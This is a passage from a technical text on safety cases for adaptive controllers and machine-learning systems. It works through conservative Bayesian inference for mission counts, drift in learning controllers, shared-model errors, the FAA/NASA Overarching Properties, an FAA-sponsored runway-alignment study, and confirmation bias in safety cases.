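| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The loop is stable for all permitted coefficients, including while they change | Stability proof, bench measurements of the delay | The delay may be longer when the computer is busy |
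| The vehicle keeps its distance from the seabed | 100,000 simulated dives | The simulator may leave out a force that acts on the real vehicle |
| The monitor and the weight save the vehicle if the controller fails | 300 releases in a tank, 10 at sea | The sonar may lose the seabed when the vehicle pitches steeply |
| The analysis has missed nothing important | Missions without a loss | The sea may have been calm, or the controller may have changed since |

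The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a different design or a narrower claim. For example, measuring the delay on a fully loaded computer would answer the defeater in the first row. Any defeater that nobody can answer should stay in the case, where the owner will see it before deciding.

The last row raises the question of how many missions are enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points to a statistical method that takes the other evidence into account.

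### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior belief about every possible failure probability, and a developer can rarely justify so much detail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that choosing a mathematically convenient prior adds assumptions nobody has defended. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the result. The problem is acute for robots in extreme environments, where operators effectively collect only data without catastrophic failures (*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, 2018).

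Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that the developer can defend. It gives the result for the least favourable prior that fits this partial belief.

Suppose the proofs and simulations justify 90 percent confidence that the survey vehicle's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per mission. The owner wants 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 percent. The partial belief does not specify where the other 10 percent of the probability lies. If it lay at a failure probability of one half, a few missions would almost certainly expose the bad controller. The least favourable prior puts it just above 1 percent, where the controller breaks the claim but can easily complete a long run of missions. It puts the favourable 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst value the belief allows. After *n* missions without a failure, the confidence is then at least

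0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

More generally, let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most *ε*, let *q* be the limit in the claim, and let *c* be the confidence the owner requires. Solving for *n* gives

n ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − q)]

The survey vehicle needs to complete 76 missions without a failure if a prior is used, and 299 if not. "Confidence" has a different meaning for each figure. A controller that fails on 1 percent of missions has at most a 5 percent chance of completing 299 without a failure, but a 47 percent chance of completing 76. The shorter test is therefore weak evidence by itself. It reduces a doubt of 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the rest of the confidence comes from the proofs and simulations.

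Zhao and colleagues found a similar reduction for self-driving cars. Under the classical method, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95 percent confidence that a car's fatality rate is no worse than a human driver's. If the developer has 90 percent prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough.

A prior that is least favourable for one claim may be too favourable for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. For example, an owner who wants to know the expected number of losses must search again for the worst prior.

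### If the 90 percent is too generous

The number of missions depends strongly on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 70% | 211 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

The first row shows zero because someone who is already 95 percent sure of the stricter limit needs no missions to be 95 percent sure of the looser one. If the initial confidence in the stricter limit is below about 49 percent, the method requires more missions than the classical 299. The number of missions depends much less on the stricter limit than on the confidence in it. If the developer can defend only 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, still with 90 percent confidence, the requirement rises from 76 missions to 83.

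Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the prior confidence from the proportion of similar systems that passed similar verification and proved as good as expected after long service. To show with 95 percent confidence that this proportion exceeds 90 percent, a developer would need 29 such systems without an exception. Adaptive controllers for deep-sea vehicles and spacecraft have no comparable record, so the figure would rest largely on expert judgement, as the loss estimates for Autosub3 did. Prior confidence is easier to justify for a simple protective device, such as a weight release, because engineers can verify it by conventional means and may have records from many vehicles.

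The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the one in the prior, however many missions succeed. It does not make the airliner standard testable either. Even with 90 percent prior confidence in one failure per 10 billion hours, supporting a claim of one per billion would take about 830 million failure-free hours.

A single failure changes the result drastically. A nearly perfect controller would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the controller is bad. After a failure, the developer must also defend a lower limit on the failure probability. If that limit is one in a million, the survey vehicle needs 992 missions in total with only one failure. If it is one in a billion, the vehicle needs 1,680, and if there is no lower limit, no number of missions is enough. The classical plan that allows one failure needs 473.

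The record must also show whether a monitor's failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how many further correct decisions a monitor needs after one failure to regain an assessor's confidence. In one example, the number was about a thousand times higher when the calculation treated the two kinds of failure separately. A calculation that combines them can therefore seem cautious and still be much too optimistic. The distinction makes no difference before the first failure.

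### When the controller has changed

The formula assumes the same failure probability on every mission. Suppose the survey vehicle keeps its coefficients from one mission to the next and they slowly drift. Its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 on the first mission and rises by another 1 in 10,000 on each later one. The vehicle then has about a 75 percent chance of completing all 76 missions. If it does, the owner would calculate 95 percent confidence. On mission 101 the failure probability exceeds 1 percent.

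A controller that has adapted is in effect a different controller, so earlier missions are only indirect evidence about it. They are stronger evidence if operators reset the coefficients before every dive. Each mission then begins with the same controller and update law, so the failure probability per mission can stay constant in similar conditions, even though the coefficients change during the dive. However, the vehicle has to relearn the same things each time.

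Published methods restrict the use of evidence gathered before a lasting change to the controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. It treats data from earlier versions of learned components as probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the periods between significant updates, and they count further training as a significant update.

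Zhao and colleagues offer a way to keep part of the credit. The assessor states a degree of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation again uses the least favourable prior that fits. If the old version of the survey controller has completed 76 missions, and its lowest possible failure probability is practically zero, their formula gives these requirements for the new one:

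| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 95% | 79 |
| 90% | 127 |

At 90 percent, the new version needs more missions than the 76 that the old one needed from the start, because proofs and simulations supported the old version, while the calculation assumes only that the new one is probably no worse. A developer who repeats the proofs and simulations for the new version can justify the original prior again and return to 76 missions. A controller that changes after every mission cannot complete even the 20 missions in the second row without changing again during the test.

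Changes in the environment raise a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car tested in winter and then used in summer, assuming 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter data brought diminishing benefit. The paper leaves changes to the vehicle itself to future work.

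Assessors can build confidence in stages for aircraft that do not change. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that about 1,000 test flights, combined with the development evidence, might justify operating a small fleet for six months. Six months without a failure would then support operating a larger fleet for the next six. This approach works for a frozen controller, but if the controller learns in service, the evidence from each stage provides weaker support for the next.

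The formula also assumes that the missions are independent. Salako and Muhammad relaxed this assumption for a claim with the same two limits, 1 percent and 1 in 10,000. When an assessor has some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls toward zero as the failure-free run gets longer. A very long run may mean only that conditions have stayed benign. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also found that failure-free runs can eventually undermine confidence. Dives in several different currents may therefore provide stronger evidence than the same number of dives at one calm site.

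### One model behind several kinds of evidence

Engineers often build a proof, a simulator and a safety filter on the same model of the vehicle, so the three are not independent evidence for a claim, and an error in the model can affect them all. In the earlier descent to the seabed, the true braking deceleration was 0.04 metres per second squared instead of the expected 0.05. A proof, a simulator and a monitor that all used 0.05 would all wrongly indicate that the vehicle could stop in time.

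A model error shared by the proof and the simulator can greatly increase the number of missions needed. Suppose the proof alone makes an assessor 60 percent confident that the controller meets the 1-in-10,000 limit. Suppose also that a good controller always passes the simulation campaign, while a bad one passes one time in six. Passing then multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by six, giving 9 to 1. The assessor is now 90 percent confident, and the owner needs 76 missions. But if the simulator shares the model error that invalidated the proof, a bad controller might pass nine times in ten. Passing then raises the assessor's confidence only to 62.5 percent, and the owner needs 245 missions.

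The monitor may not reveal the error either. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that runtime monitoring lacks ground truth during operation. A monitor that calculates the stopping distance from the wrong deceleration has no correct value to compare it with.

A developer can make the dependence visible by giving the shared assumption its own row in the safety case. For example, one row could contain the assumption that the vehicle can always brake at 0.04 metres per second squared or more. The braking tests described earlier would support that assumption without relying on the model. A second simulator built by another team also helps, but less than it seems to, because both teams may take the same simplified drag equations from a textbook.

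### The Overarching Properties

Because several DO-178C objectives suit neural networks poorly, the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for an alternative. A developer argues directly that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
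- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

If the survey vehicle's requirements limit only its average distance from the seabed, a controller can meet them and still crash, which is a failure of intent. If a limit is written correctly but the controller breaks it when the computer is busy, that is a failure of correctness. If the controller learns to brake so hard that it shakes a sensor loose, and the requirements neither include nor prohibit such braking, that is a failure of innocuity.

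Innocuity is especially difficult to show for a neural network because engineers cannot trace its weights to requirements. If a controller learns in service, they must also consider behaviour it has not yet learned.

### A runway-alignment system at level A

The most demanding published application to machine learning may be *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study that the FAA sponsored and released in July 2026. It examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. A conventional flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assigned the system level A because loss of steering or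 wrong steering could be catastrophic; their earlier example was at level D.

The safety case contains separate arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity. The argument for intent depends on correct and complete requirements, and on training data that suit the operating conditions. To show correctness, engineers must check both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft, using data the developers have not seen. To show innocuity, they must identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and cover each with a requirement, either on the network's own software or on equipment that receives its output.

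This last option was the main addition. A network will sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, and it has no internal way to detect the error. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight management system to report a failure if the three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The evidence consisted of a hazard assessment and tests on public images, all from a flight simulator. The images show one runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The developers trained the network on 179,327 images and tested it on another 26,396. Its average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

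The study therefore shows how to structure a level A argument but does not show that this network would pass. Paul and colleagues state that their list of failure conditions is incomplete and that hard questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments. Developers still need ways to quantify a network's failure probability, test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, define which inputs are abnormal, and detect failures during operation.

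The disagreement check can also miss shared errors, because three networks trained on the same images could all make the same mistake at night and so agree. Even when the check works, it only triggers an announcement, and one of the two modes in the study has no human to take over. The requirement also does not specify the length of a cycle. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would travel 50 metres before the announcement.

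In this perception case, the networks estimate where the aircraft is, and conventional equipment steers it. Some of the method also applies to learned controllers, whose developers can trace each possible network failure to a hazard for the whole vehicle, keep training data separate from approval data, and place requirements on the component best able to catch an error.

The test evidence transfers less well to controllers. A fixed set of images can test a perception network, but a controller's tests must include the vehicle's response to its commands. Comparing three outputs is also harder, because three adaptive controllers may issue different commands that are all safe, whereas an aircraft has only one true position. Paul and colleagues describe their method as primarily a design-time method, and it covers networks that finish learning before use. For a controller that keeps learning,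 the developer would need further arguments about the update law and the limits on what it can change.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would prefer that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

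A military accident supports her criticism. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The long service record had made them less careful in looking for faults, and developers who use such records to justify a prior run the same risk.

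Defenders of safety cases reply that other assurance methods are open to the same bias. A team working through the DO-178C objectives also wants to pass, and a checklist reveals less of the team's reasoning. This is fair, but it does not show that reviewers of safety cases find more faults, and there seems to be little experimental evidence either way.

A more constructive reply is to require a search for defeaters, which are doubts about the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby propose this in Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of safety case. In 2025, Späth and colleagues used defeaters to examine Overarching Properties arguments for three machine-learning systems. Developers may still list only the doubts they can answer, so the owner should assign the search to reviewers who gain nothing from approval.

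Conservative Bayesian inference removes one opportunity for bias because the developer no longer chooses a convenient prior in full, although they still choose the 90 percent figure. A reviewer who considers 70 percent more realistic can ask for 211 missions instead of 76, and the two can then debate the evidence for that percentage.
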